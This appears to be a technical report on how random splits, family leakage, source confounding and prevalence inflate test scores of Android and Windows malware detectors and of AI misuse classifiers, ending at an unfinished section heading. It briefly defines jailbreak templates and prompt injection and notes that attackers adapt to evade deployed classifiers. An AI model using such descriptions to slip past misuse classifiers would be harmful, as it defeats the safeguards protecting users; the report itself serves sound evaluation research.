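# Time, family and source bias in the evaluation of security classifiers and AI content classifiers

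## Why can a classifier score well in a test and poorly in use?

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort items into classes. Security companies use classifiers to find malicious programs among the files that reach a customer's computer. Online platforms use them to find abusive posts, and companies that run chatbots use them to catch requests for help with serious harm. Developers try to predict how well a classifier will work in use by testing it on labelled items it was not trained on.

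A test score can be a poor forecast of how a classifier will perform in use. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) evaluated Drebin, a well-known detector of Android malware. Drebin's F1 score (a measure explained below, with a maximum of 1) was 0.91 in a test that ignored dates, but 0.58 when it was trained only on apps older than the ones it was tested on.

The classifiers that protect AI systems are newer than malware detectors and have their own vocabulary. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, for instance by wrapping the request in a role-play. Many jailbreaks are templates into which a user can paste any request. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that the model will read while working for someone else. A guard model is a separate model that labels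 prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. A probe is a much smaller classifier that uses a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer, to predict whether a text is harmful. This report uses "misuse classifier" for any classifier meant to catch harmful requests, jailbreaks or prompt injections sent to an AI system.

### The random split and what it assumes

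A model that simply repeated the labels of its training examples would get a perfect score on them but could still fail on everything else, as *Cross-validation*, a guide in the manual of the widely used software library scikit-learn, points out. So developers divide their data into a training set, from which the classifier learns, and a test set, which they hold back. The simplest method is a random split, in which they randomly assign, say, 80% of the items to the training set and the rest to the test set, regardless of date or origin. In k-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into k parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat this until each part has served once as the test set. They report the average score.

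The justification for this is statistical. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, set it out in a form that applies to any classifier. Suppose there is a distribution D from which all items x and their correct labels y come. What the developer cares about is the probability that the classifier f gets a fresh draw from D wrong:

L_D(f) = P(f(x) ≠ y)

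Nobody has D, so the developer can't compute the error rate on it directly and uses the error rate on the test set instead. If the test items are independent draws from D, and nobody has used them to tune the classifier, the two rates differ only by sampling error. With 10,000 test items, a 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point either way.

Using a test score to predict how a classifier will perform in use assumes that all the items come from the same distribution and that they are independent of one another. The scikit-learn documentation describes independence as the generating process having no memory of the samples it has already produced, and warns that real data rarely satisfy both assumptions. Security data violate both. The distribution of malware changes from one year to the next, and samples are not independent because malware authors produce many variants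 from the same code.

A random split hides these violations. It spreads programs from every month and every family across the training and test sets, so the two sets resemble each other. But both come from the files the developer happened to collect, so their resemblance doesn't guarantee that the files arriving next month will be similar.

### Ten families of ten programs

In a toy example, a dataset contains 100 malicious programs and 100 harmless ones. The malicious programs fall into ten malware families (sets of malicious programs that share code or origin), each with ten nearly identical members. The harmless programs have nothing in common with the malware or with each other. A simple classifier memorises the malicious programs in its training set and flags any new program that closely matches one of them.

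A random split puts 80 of the malicious programs in the training set and 20 in the test set, and divides the harmless ones the same way. On average, about seven of a malicious test program's nine siblings are in the training set. The chance that none of them are is roughly one in 19 million. The classifier therefore catches all 20 malicious test programs and flags no harmless ones, which gives it a perfect score.

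Suppose the developer splits by family instead, with eight families for training and two for testing. The same classifier catches nothing at all.

Which result is closer to this classifier's performance in use depends on the share u of incoming malware that belongs to families absent from training. The classifier will catch 1 − u of the incoming malware. With u = 0.3 it catches 70%, so the random split overstates its performance by 30 percentage points and the family split understates it by 70. A perfect score on the random split required only recognizing known families, so it doesn't measure how the classifier handles new ones. K-fold cross-validation has the same weakness because, as Pendlebury and colleagues explain, it will probably put at least one member of every family into the training data.

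A group is any set of items with a common origin, such as a malware family, the prompts built on one jailbreak template, or one author's posts. A group-disjoint split puts each group entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. A time-ordered split makes every training item older than every test item. Each split leaves a problem that the other prevents. A family that stays active for years will appear on both sides of a time-ordered split, and a group-disjoint split may put this year's families in the training data and last year's in the test data.

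Real datasets can resemble the toy example. *On Impact of Semantically Similar Apps in Android Malware Datasets* (2021) compared the sequences of machine instructions in the 5,560 malicious apps in the Drebin dataset and found that almost half are exact copies of others. *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (Liu, Caragea and colleagues, 2024) examined data from a study that took dates into account. It still found that roughly 10% to 40% of test apps, depending on the month and the dataset, had exactly the same numerical description as a training app, so a classifier could not tell the two apart.

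Some of this overlap is legitimate, because old malware keeps circulating and a deployed detector will have to classify it. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) treat dependence between training and test items as a fault unless the claim concerns a population with the same dependence. A random split can therefore support a claim that a classifier recognises further variants of known families, but not a claim that it detects new malware.

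### Why precision depends on how common harm is

The scores themselves need some care, because one of the most quoted can collapse without any change in the classifier. Four counts describe the outcome of a test. True positives (TP) are harmful items that the classifier flags, and false negatives (FN) are harmful items that it misses. False positives (FP) are harmless items that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are harmless items that it lets through. From these come:

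- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful items caught
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless items wrongly flagged
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that really are harmful
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either of them is low

Most classifiers give each item a numerical score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which an item is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Raff and Nicholas (2020), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges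 for Windows Malware Classification*, consider AUC well suited to ranking a backlog of files for analysts.

AUC is not well suited to evaluating a filter that must rarely flag innocent users. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024) compared two detectors of flaws in source code with nearly equal AUCs, 0.984 and 0.986. At a false positive rate of 2.9%, the first caught 82% of the flaws and the second 96%.

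Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of all items that are harmful. Call the prevalence π, the recall r and the false positive rate f. Out of N items, πN are harmful and the classifier flags πrN of them. The other (1 − π)N are harmless and it flags (1 − π)fN of those. Divide the correct flags by all flags, and N cancels:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Take a classifier with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.01, and give it 100,000 items.

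| Prevalence | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

In the last row, eleven out of twelve alarms are false. The developer would have to cut the false positive rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,100 to raise precision to one half at the same prevalence and recall. Security researchers call this problem the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson described it for intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that people in the field still have no clear idea of what counts as a low false alarm rate.

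F1 scores from two tests are comparable only if the tests have similar prevalence, meaning the share of items that are harmful. Pendlebury and colleagues collected estimates of malware's share of Android apps that range from 6% to 18.8%, but a developer can easily build a test set that is half malware. Recall, false positive rate and AUC don't depend on prevalence, as long as both tests contain the same kinds of harmful items and the same kinds of harmless items.

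### Five reasons for a lower score on new data

Suppose a classifier gets an AUC of 0.95 in its developer's test and 0.75 on somebody else's data a year later. The drop has at least five possible causes, and several may apply at once. Only some of them mean that the 0.95 was inflated, which here means that part of the score exists only because the test was easier than deployment in a way the developer could have avoided.

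Leakage between training and test data is the clearest case. The toy dataset has this problem, and so does any split that puts copies of an item in both sets or lets a classifier train on items newer than those it is tested on. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of tissue images that aimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but had images of the same patients in both sets. Leakage inflates the score when the claim is about new patients or new malware.

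Ignoring dates can inflate a test score by very different amounts. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared random with time-ordered evaluation on 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, using training sets of equal size. Random evaluation gave an AUC 0.023 higher on average. It gave no advantage on 92 datasets of currency prices, which were chosen because past prices should carry no usable information about future ones. On credit card fraud, the gap was 0.12 in a sample of 20,000 rows but only 0.013 in the full data. All these datasets are tables of numbers, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to programs or text. The pattern makes sense, though, because ignoring dates raises the score only where the data change over time.

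Source confounding can occur even when training and test data don't overlap. If harmful and harmless items come from different sources, a classifier can score well by recognising the source. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports an example using chest X-rays pooled from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one system and 1.2% of those from the other, so ranking the images by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A neural network trained on the pooled images reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two systems, but 0.815 on images from a third.

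The researchers then built training sets that differed only in the two hospitals' pneumonia rates. With equal rates, the network did about as well at the third hospital as in the internal test. With a tenfold difference, its internal score rose, but the gain did not carry over to the third hospital.

Malware research has the same problem. Arp and colleagues trained a classifier on harmless apps from Google's app store and malicious ones from Chinese stores, and found the address play.google.com among its five strongest signs of a harmless app. When they took both kinds from Google's store, recall fell from 0.964 to 0.846. This shortcut came from how the researchers assembled the data. A random split cannot expose it, because the shortcut works equally well in the training and test sets and so inflates the test score.

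Concept drift is a change over time in the data a classifier meets, or in how that data relates to the labels. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, write it as a change in the joint distribution of inputs X and labels y between one time and the next:

P_t(X, y) ≠ P_{t+1}(X, y), where P(X, y) = P(X) × P(y | X)

Either factor can change. A new malware family or jailbreak template changes P(X), the mix of inputs, without changing the standard for calling something harmful. If a neutral word becomes a slur, P(y | X) changes, because the same sentence now deserves a different label.

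Drift does not by itself inflate an earlier score. If a developer trains a classifier on data up to June and tests it on data from July, the score fairly measures performance in July, even if the classifier is useless by the following summer. The score is inflated when the developer shuffles several years of data together before splitting it into training and test sets, because the classifier has then already seen examples from every period.

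A classifier may also score lower on a new test set because the new examples are harder. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every model they tried lost accuracy, mostly between 11 and 14 percentage points. Their explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracy returned nearly to its original level. Roth cites the drop as evidence that years of tuning against the old test set had inflated scores on it. Recht and colleagues concluded otherwise, because the models kept almost the same order and the better ones, which had had the most opportunity for such tuning, tended to lose slightly less.

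A drop of this kind doesn't discredit the old score unless somebody made the old test too easy, which sometimes happens. Raff and Nicholas describe a common way of labelling programs using several dozen antivirus products. It labels a file malicious if more than 30% of the products flag it and harmless if none does, and discards the rest. The discarded files are the difficult ones, and a deployed detector will have to judge them.

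The fifth reason is a difference in labelling rules. Raff and Nicholas note that other researchers call a file malicious once four products flag it. A file flagged by six products out of sixty is malware under that rule but is left out of the data under the 30% rule. Text leaves more room for disagreement. If one team labels every insult as abuse and another labels only threats, a classifier that learned the first team's rule will produce false positives on the second team's data, even though it works as its developer intended. In the notation above, this looks the same as drift in P(y | X), but only the annotators' instructions have changed. The original score is not inflated, but it measured agreement with a different rule from the one now applied.

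None of the splits described so far accounts for attackers who adapt to the classifier. Raff and Nicholas report a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained a program to choose among changes that leave a malicious file's function intact. Some of the altered files got past several commercial antivirus products, although the program had no knowledge of how those products worked. A time-ordered test set contains attackers' responses to earlier detectors, but it can't contain their response to a detector that hasn't been released. Even a test with no leakage, no confounding and accurate dates may therefore overstate how well a classifier will perform once people have a reason to evade it.

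## How much did ignoring dates inflate Android malware results?

Android apps are well suited to studying the effect of dates because every app file includes the date its developer compiled the code. AndroZoo, an archive at the University of Luxembourg, collects apps from Google's store and several others. By early 2019 it held more than 8.5 million apps, most with verdicts from dozens of antivirus products. Researchers have used it to retest two detectors whose reported results were excellent.

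Drebin (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) is the simpler of the two. It extracts features from each app without running it, such as the permissions the app requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses in its code. There are about 545,000 possible features, and each gets a weight during training. To classify an app, Drebin adds up the weights of the app's features and flags the app if the total exceeds a threshold. On 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious apps, it caught 94% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%.

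Mariconti, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2016), in *MaMaDroid*, looked at the order in which an app calls system functions. They replaced each function with the software package it belongs to and counted how often a call to package k follows a call to package j. Writing that count as O_jk, they turned it into a probability:

P_jk = O_jk / Σ_i O_ji

With 340 packages, this gives 115,600 numbers per app, which they fed to a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees. They expected the detector to degrade slowly, since Android's packages change less often than its individual functions. Their best F1 was 0.99. On apps newer than the training data, they reported an average F1 of 0.87 after one year and 0.73 after two.

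### Earlier work on training with future data

*Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015) traces the idea of keeping training data older than test data to a 2006 study by Kolter and Maloof. But most researchers still used cross-validation. *Machine Learning-Based Malware Detection for Android Applications* (Allix, Bissyandé and colleagues, 2014) reviewed eight recent Android detectors, including Drebin, and found no sign that anyone had put the data in date order.

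They then measured the effect on about 200,000 apps from 2011 to 2013. They trained a detector on the apps of a single month and tested it on each later month. For comparison, they trained another on apps drawn at random from the whole period, with the same number of malicious and harmless apps as in that month. The amount of training data therefore can't explain the difference between the two. The detector with the random training set had a roughly stable F1 throughout. The one that knew only a single month got considerably worse as the test months moved away from it. (The random draw could include some of the test apps themselves, which would add to its advantage.)

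The single-month detectors lost recall but kept their precision, which averaged around 0.8. Most of the apps they flagged were still malware, though they missed a growing share of the malware.

### The same detectors under four test designs

Pendlebury and colleagues went further by varying the dates and the share of malware separately. They sampled 129,728 AndroZoo apps from January 2014 to December 2016, of which 116,993 were harmless and 12,735 malicious. An app counted as malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it and as harmless if none did. They left out apps flagged by one to three products, about 13% of the archive. Malware made up about 10% of the sample overall and between 8% and 12% in any month.

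They also ran their copy of Drebin on its original data and reproduced its original F1 of about 0.94, so the lower scores that follow are unlikely to come from faulty code. This table shows F1 scores when the training and test data have the same share of malware.

| Test design | Drebin, 10% malware | MaMaDroid, 10% malware | Drebin, 90% malware | MaMaDroid, 90% malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation over all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
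| Training apps newer than test apps | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

At 10% malware, going from cross-validation to date order costs Drebin 0.33 and MaMaDroid 0.51.

Training the detectors on new apps and testing them on old ones lowers their scores less than the reverse. Pendlebury and colleagues consider these high scores unsurprising, since recent malware probably includes variants of older families. Even so, both detectors did worse than under cross-validation. Allix and colleagues had also found that detectors lose accuracy on apps much older than their training data, and suggested that new data contain too few examples of old malware. Cross-validation avoids the problem in both directions because the detectors train on apps from every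 period.

The design with mismatched periods is a form of source confounding in which the source is a date. The test malware is newer than the training malware, as it should be, but the harmless apps come from other years. Android adds system functions with each release, so a detector can separate the classes by checking which functions an app uses. Under this design, Drebin scored 0.19 higher than in proper date order, and MaMaDroid scored 0.33 higher. MaMaDroid's original data had this fault, with harmless apps from April to November 2013 and from March 2016, and malware from five periods between 2010 and 2016.

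The scores in the columns with 90% malware shouldn't reassure readers, because a program that flagged every app without examining it would have a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1 on such data, for an F1 of 0.95. Drebin's 0.94 in date order is no better. MaMaDroid's published 0.99 came from a test with 86% malware.

Pendlebury and colleagues also kept the apps in date order but gave the training and test sets different shares of malware. With 10% malware in training and 90% in the test, Drebin had an F1 of 0.62 and MaMaDroid 0.33. With 90% in training and 10% in the test, they had 0.45 and 0.30. A detector trained mostly on malware flags more apps overall, so it catches more malware but raises many more false alarms, which lower its F1 when the test has a realistic share of malware.

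### Three constraints on a fair test

Pendlebury and colleagues derived three conditions from these results. Let Tr be the training set, Ts the test set and time(s) the date of app s. They divided the test period into slots of length Δ, such as one month.

- **Training before testing.** Every training app is strictly older than every test app: time(s_i) < time(s_j) for all s_i in Tr and all s_j in Ts.
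- **Same period for both classes.** The malicious and the harmless apps in a test slot both come from that slot: t ≤ time(s) < t + Δ for every app s in the slot that begins at t. The two classes in the training data should share a period too.
- **Realistic malware share in the test.** If δ is the malware share in the test data and σ̂ the estimated share in the wild, then δ ≈ σ̂. For Android they set σ̂ at 10%.

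The last condition leaves the training data alone. A developer may train on any mixture, as long as the test resembles deployment.

Allix and colleagues and Miller and colleagues had already argued that classifiers should be trained on older apps than they are tested on. Pendlebury and colleagues added the other two conditions, and MaMaDroid shows why they were needed. Its developers tested it on later apps and still reported an F1 of 0.73 two years after training. When it was tested in date order with a realistic share of malware, its F1 averaged 0.32 over two years. The two figures come from different sets of apps, so the conditions may not account for the whole difference.

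A high share of malware in the test set can also make the inflation from mismatched dates look small. *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection* (2022) reports an F1 of 0.99 when the dates of malicious and harmless apps did not match, and 0.92 to 0.95 when they did. Half the apps in this test were malware, so false alarms had little effect on the F1. The published precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 0.6% in one mismatched setting and 8% in the baseline with matching dates. If those rates and the recall stayed the same but only 10% of the apps were malware, the F1 scores would be about 0.97 and 0.70, widening the gap from 0.07 to 0.27.

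### Area under time and the new ranking

A single F1 for two years of test data doesn't reveal whether a detector failed at once or slowly. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore computed the F1 for each month separately and averaged the results into a measure they call area under time, or AUT. For a performance measure f and N test slots:

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ_{k=1}^{N−1} [f(x_k) + f(x_{k+1})] / 2

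Here f(x_k) is the score in slot k. The formula averages the scores for each pair of neighbouring months, then averages the results. If a detector's F1 is 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 in four successive months, the neighbouring pairs average 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, and the AUT is (0.85 + 0.75 + 0.65) / 3 = 0.75.

A detector that scored 0.75 every month would have the same AUT, and so would one that improved from 0.60 to 0.90. An AUT also means little without the length of the test period, because a longer period usually includes more months in which the detector is out of date.

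Pendlebury and colleagues used AUT to compare Drebin and MaMaDroid with a neural network that takes the same features as Drebin, which they later called DeepDrebin. MaMaDroid had the best published scores of the three, but most of its lead came from the share of malware in the data. With 10% malware, its F1 under cross-validation was 0.83, while Drebin and DeepDrebin both scored around 0.9. When tested in date order over 24 months, DeepDrebin had an AUT of 0.64, Drebin 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32, although Drebin was ahead of DeepDrebin for the first few months.

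So the published scores ranked the weakest detector first. This seems to me a more serious consequence of a bad test than inflated scores, because a developer could still choose the right detector if every score were too high by the same amount.

The reasons for the different rates of decay are less certain. Pendlebury and colleagues suggest that MaMaDroid's call patterns went out of date quickly and that Drebin relied too heavily on a few features that worked well in 2014, but they did not test either explanation. All three detectors failed mainly by missing malware, as in Allix and colleagues' experiments. Averaged over the 24 months, MaMaDroid's precision was 0.77 and its recall was only 0.20.

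The classifiers' unfamiliarity with new malware explains only part of that loss. When Pendlebury and colleagues removed harmless apps from MaMaDroid's training data until half of the remaining apps were malware, its AUT rose from 0.32 to 0.53, with no newer apps added. False alarms over two years also rose, from 274 to 4,160. The same kind of adjustment raised Drebin's AUT by 0.04 and DeepDrebin's by 0.01.

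### What updating recovers and what it costs

A company that sells a malware detector would not normally leave it unchanged for two years. Pendlebury and colleagues compared three ways of slowing the decay. In full retraining, people label all of each month's new apps, and the detector learns from them before the next month begins. In active learning, people label only the apps about which the detector is least certain. With rejection, the detector sets aside apps it is uncertain about for a person to inspect, instead of classifying them.

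| Method | Apps to label over 24 months | Drebin AUT | MaMaDroid AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Active learning, 1% of apps | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Active learning, 5% of apps | 3,589 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Active learning, 25% of apps | 17,989 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Full retraining | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Labeling 1% of the apps, about one a day, gave Drebin more than half of the improvement it got from full retraining. Labeling more than 25% made almost no further difference.

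Full retraining would have required about 98 labels a day. Pendlebury and colleagues say an average company can label 80 apps a day, a figure they take from a simulation in which Miller and colleagues used it as the review budget. Pendlebury and colleagues also studied only a small sample of the apps in circulation, so a company that labelled 1% of everything it received would need far more than one label a day.

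Rejection gave mixed results. Drebin set aside 10,283 apps, about one in seven, and its AUT on the rest was 0.72. This score is not directly comparable with those in the table because it excludes the hardest apps. MaMaDroid set aside 3,595 apps, and its AUT fell slightly, to 0.28. It reached 0.68 only after the change to its training mixture, and then it set aside a third of all the test apps.

Training a detector on its own predictions can't replace the work of labelling. Allix and colleagues found that replacing the training data each month with the detector's latest predictions maintained precision, but recall fell steadily. Adding the predictions to the existing training data instead kept recall near its original level but lowered precision.

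### Two more years of apps

Pendlebury and colleagues published an extended version of the study in 2024, with Zeliang Kan as first author, covering 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They again trained on apps from 2014, but this time tested on apps from the next four years. They kept Drebin and DeepDrebin and dropped MaMaDroid because of its earlier results.

Under cross-validation, Drebin scored 0.85 and DeepDrebin 0.84. Their AUTs over 48 months were 0.50 and 0.49. The neural network's advantage had disappeared, and the researchers withdrew their earlier suggestion that it was the more durable detector. Breaking the AUT down by year shows where the advantage had come from:

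| Year after training | Drebin AUT | DeepDrebin AUT |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Third | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Fourth | 0.39 | 0.37 |

DeepDrebin was ahead only in the second year, which the original study had included and on which its ranking depended.

Drawing malware and harmless apps from different years raised Drebin's F1 in the original study, but with the new data in the extended study, it lowered F1 to 0.30, compared with 0.47 in proper date order. A plausible explanation is that a shortcut based on dates helps only if it still works in the test data. If new harmless apps have the date-related features that used to indicate malware, the shortcut produces errors. Mismatched dates therefore make a score unreliable but don't always inflate it.

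Outside Android, the researchers found much less decay. A Windows malware detector trained on three months of data had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months. Its F1 dropped after January 2018, but the dataset's creators had deliberately put more elusive malware into the 2018 part, so the harder test set probably caused at least some of the drop. A detector of malicious PDF files had an AUT of 0.97, but over only ten weeks, which may be too short for much to change.

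### How much of the drop is the test's fault?

With full retraining, the detector classifies each month's apps before it learns from them, so the evaluation follows date order. Retraining also removes most of the decay that comes from leaving a detector unchanged. Any remaining gap between the full-retraining score and the cross-validation score is therefore a rough estimate of how much cross-validation overstates performance, even for a company that updates its detector every month.

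| Study and detector | Cross-validation F1 | Full retraining AUT | No update AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Drebin | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Original, MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Extended, Drebin | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Extended, DeepDrebin | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.49 |

For Drebin in the original study, monthly updates recover 0.24 of the 0.33 drop, leaving 0.09. In the extended study, 0.06 remains for Drebin and 0.02 for DeepDrebin. By this estimate, at least 70% of each drop is drift that a developer can counter by retraining, and the rest is the advantage gained from training on apps newer than the test apps.

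Drebin's scores soon after training suggest a similar figure. In the first three months of the extended test, before it had much time to age, its AUT was 0.75, 0.10 below its cross-validation score.

Factors other than dates may have affected both estimates. In the original study, cross-validation trained on about 117,000 apps, while the detector without updates trained only on the roughly 58,000 from 2014, so some of the drop may come from having less data. Allix and colleagues used training sets of equal size, and their results make it unlikely that less data explains the whole drop. All of these figures also come from one archive, and the choice of app stores can change scores even when the training apps are older than the test apps.

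The part of the 0.33 difference due to drift counts as inflation if the published F1 of 0.91 is for a detector that will go two years without an update. If the detector will get new labelled data every month, most of the difference won't occur in use.

Miller and colleagues found that date order mattered even less for a detector that they retrained every week, but that the age of the labels mattered a lot. They used 1.1 million files submitted between 2012 and 2014 to VirusTotal, a website that runs each file through dozens of antivirus products. At a false positive rate of 1%, cross-validation and a time-ordered test both gave a recall of 92% with labels from scans made months after the files first appeared. Recall fell to 76% when the researchers allowed only labels that existed at the time of training.

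Antivirus products often miss new malware at first. Of the files that VirusTotal scanned more than once, 29.6% were flagged by at least five more products in the last scan than in the first. Training a detector on the later verdicts gives it labels that were not available when the malware first appeared.

Pendlebury and colleagues ended their data in 2016 partly to give antivirus verdicts time to settle. This made their labels more accurate, but their retraining results are realistic only if a developer knows each app's settled label within a month. Drebin's score of 0.82 with full retraining is therefore probably too high, and a company that retrains monthly would probably get a score more than 0.09 below its cross-validation result.

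## What happens when whole malware families are kept out of training?

Even when every test file is newer than the training files, the test may include only malware families that were in the training data. In *DeepOrigin*, Cordonsky, Rosenberg and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to tell 14 Windows malware families apart. Every training file appeared before 18 January 2017 and every test file after it, but all 14 families were in both sets. The network named the right family for 97% of the test files. Measuring how well a detector handles new families requires a family split, which keeps whole families out of training.

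### How a file gets its family name

A family split depends on the family labels. *MOTIF* (Joyce, Amlani and colleagues, 2021) reports that an analyst needs about ten hours on average to examine one unfamiliar sample fully, so hardly anyone labels a large dataset by hand. Most researchers collect the names that antivirus products give each file and merge them with a tool such as AVClass. AVClass splits each product's label into words, discards those that describe a file type or a behaviour, replaces known aliases with a single name, and picks the family with the most votes.

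*ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which nine products flag the same file. Six identify the Andromeda family, under the names Andromeda, Androm, Gamarue or Wauchos. Two give only generic labels, and one wrongly suggests Zbot. A tool that treats the four names as aliases counts six votes for Andromeda, while one that treats them as separate families finds a tie between Andromeda and Gamarue.

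Family labels used in practice are often wrong. The MOTIF dataset contains 3,095 Windows files from 454 families, with labels taken from experts' published analyses. AVClass, which labels files by a vote among antivirus products, named the right family for only 47% of them. For 19% of the files, no antivirus product had given the right name, so no voting method could have found it.

A family split depends on how samples are grouped, so a wrong name does no harm if every member of the family gets the same one. AVClass was better at grouping samples than at naming them. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.76 for keeping different families apart and 0.67 for keeping members of one family together. If it scatters one family across two names, its members can land on both sides of the split, and the test then includes malware from a family the detector has trained on. Merging two families under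 one name doesn't cause this leak, because both families land on the same side.

The ClarAVy tool is more accurate than AVClass but still mislabelled 168 files as the banking malware Zeus. Of these, 133 came from Citadel, Gameover Zeus and five other families that criminals built from Zeus's source code. If a researcher puts Zeus in the training set and Citadel in the test set, the mislabelled Citadel files end up in training. Correct labels would not fully solve the problem, because all Citadel files share code with Zeus. Joyce and colleagues acknowledge in *MOTIF* that the line between an alias and a variant is often unclear.

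Family labels also change over time. In *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023) fetched new antivirus reports for 239,417 files 54 days after they finished collecting the files, and 9.7% now had a different family label. Researchers could keep only the files on which antivirus products agree, but earlier work cited in *AVClass2* (2020) shows that this favours samples that are easier to label.

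### What else the split has to separate

Harmless programs don't belong to malware families, but their versions resemble each other. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) describes a design that puts all versions of a harmless program in the same data split. The design also keeps only one file from each group with identical executable code and splits the malware by date.

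The family also has to stay out of every later step of development. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a paper on website attacks, keeps one type of attack out of both the training data and the data used to adjust the detectors' scores and set their thresholds. Even this can't guarantee that the attack is new to a pretrained model, because companies don't fully document what their models were trained on.

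A train-test split can pass its checks and still fail because it divides the data by the wrong property. *KinyaMed* (2026) reports such a case in a text dataset unrelated to malware. No family appeared in both training and test data, and no test text exactly copied a training text. But all 114,321 test items were built on a phrase that also occurred in training, and the phrase determined the label.

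### 184 families tested against each other

Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?*, wanted harder tests because researchers can't tell from a small public dataset whether a new detector is better when existing ones already score above 99%. They took the 184 most frequent families in a public collection of Windows malware, labelled with AVClass, and used 8,000 training files and 2,000 test files from each. Their harmless files came from a different public dataset.

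They first trained MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, on one family at a time together with 8,000 harmless files. They tested each of the 184 resulting detectors on all 184 families. The results form a table M, where M[t, v] is the recall on family v of the detector trained on family t. Depending on the training family, a detector had high recall on many other families or almost none outside its own.

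Patel and colleagues then used the table to build splits of a chosen difficulty:

1. Set a target recall τ of 0.9 for an Easy split, 0.5 for Medium or 0.25 for Hard.
2. List every pair of families for which M[t, v] is within 0.05 of τ.
3. Draw a pair at random. Add t to the training families and v to the test families if every combination of a training family and a test family stays within the tolerance.
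4. Stop at ten training and ten test families. If the search gets stuck, widen the tolerance by 0.05 and continue.

They made ten splits at each level and trained four detectors on them. One detector counts short byte sequences, while MalConv and its successor MalConvGCT read raw bytes. The fourth, XGBoost, combines many decision trees that use features designed by experts on Windows programs. The table gives the detectors' accuracy in percent, and "Normal" means the ordinary task without a family split.

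| Split | XGBoost | Byte sequences | MalConvGCT | MalConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.64 | 94.87 | 93.29 | 91.14 |
| Easy | 99.08 | 79.48 | 83.43 | 85.88 |
| Medium | 90.80 | 66.06 | 61.51 | 63.81 |
| Hard | 72.80 | 58.52 | 33.49 | 44.73 |

Neither the Hard nor the Easy scores estimate performance in use, because malware doesn't reach customers the way the search chose families. For the Hard splits, it chose families where training on some helps a detector little with the others, and for the Easy splits it did the opposite. The Easy scores do show that keeping families apart can reduce performance only slightly, since XGBoost lost just 0.56 percentage points. Its error rate still rose from 0.36% to 0.92%, which matters to a company with millions of customers. On the same splits, the detector that counts byte sequences lost 15 points, so the size of the loss also depends on the classifier.

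I would be careful with the exact size of the drops. Patel and colleagues say that a random split of the same size gives at least 90% accuracy, but they don't describe the training data behind the Normal scores. Part of the difference may come from training on only ten families. The Hard scores for MalConv and MalConvGCT are also odd, because both are below 50%. If half the test files are harmless, as the file counts imply, a detector that never flagged anything would score 50%, so either these two flagged many harmless files or the figures are really recall.

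The choice of families can matter more than their number. When Patel and colleagues trained MalConv on the families that had generalised best, its average recall across all 184 families stayed between 71% and 81%, whether they used five families or 35. Recall on individual families varied widely. When they trained it on the ten families that had generalised worst, it caught nearly all the malware from those ten and almost none from the others. A researcher who tests only one family split may therefore get a good or bad result by luck.

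### Recall on 1,500 unseen families

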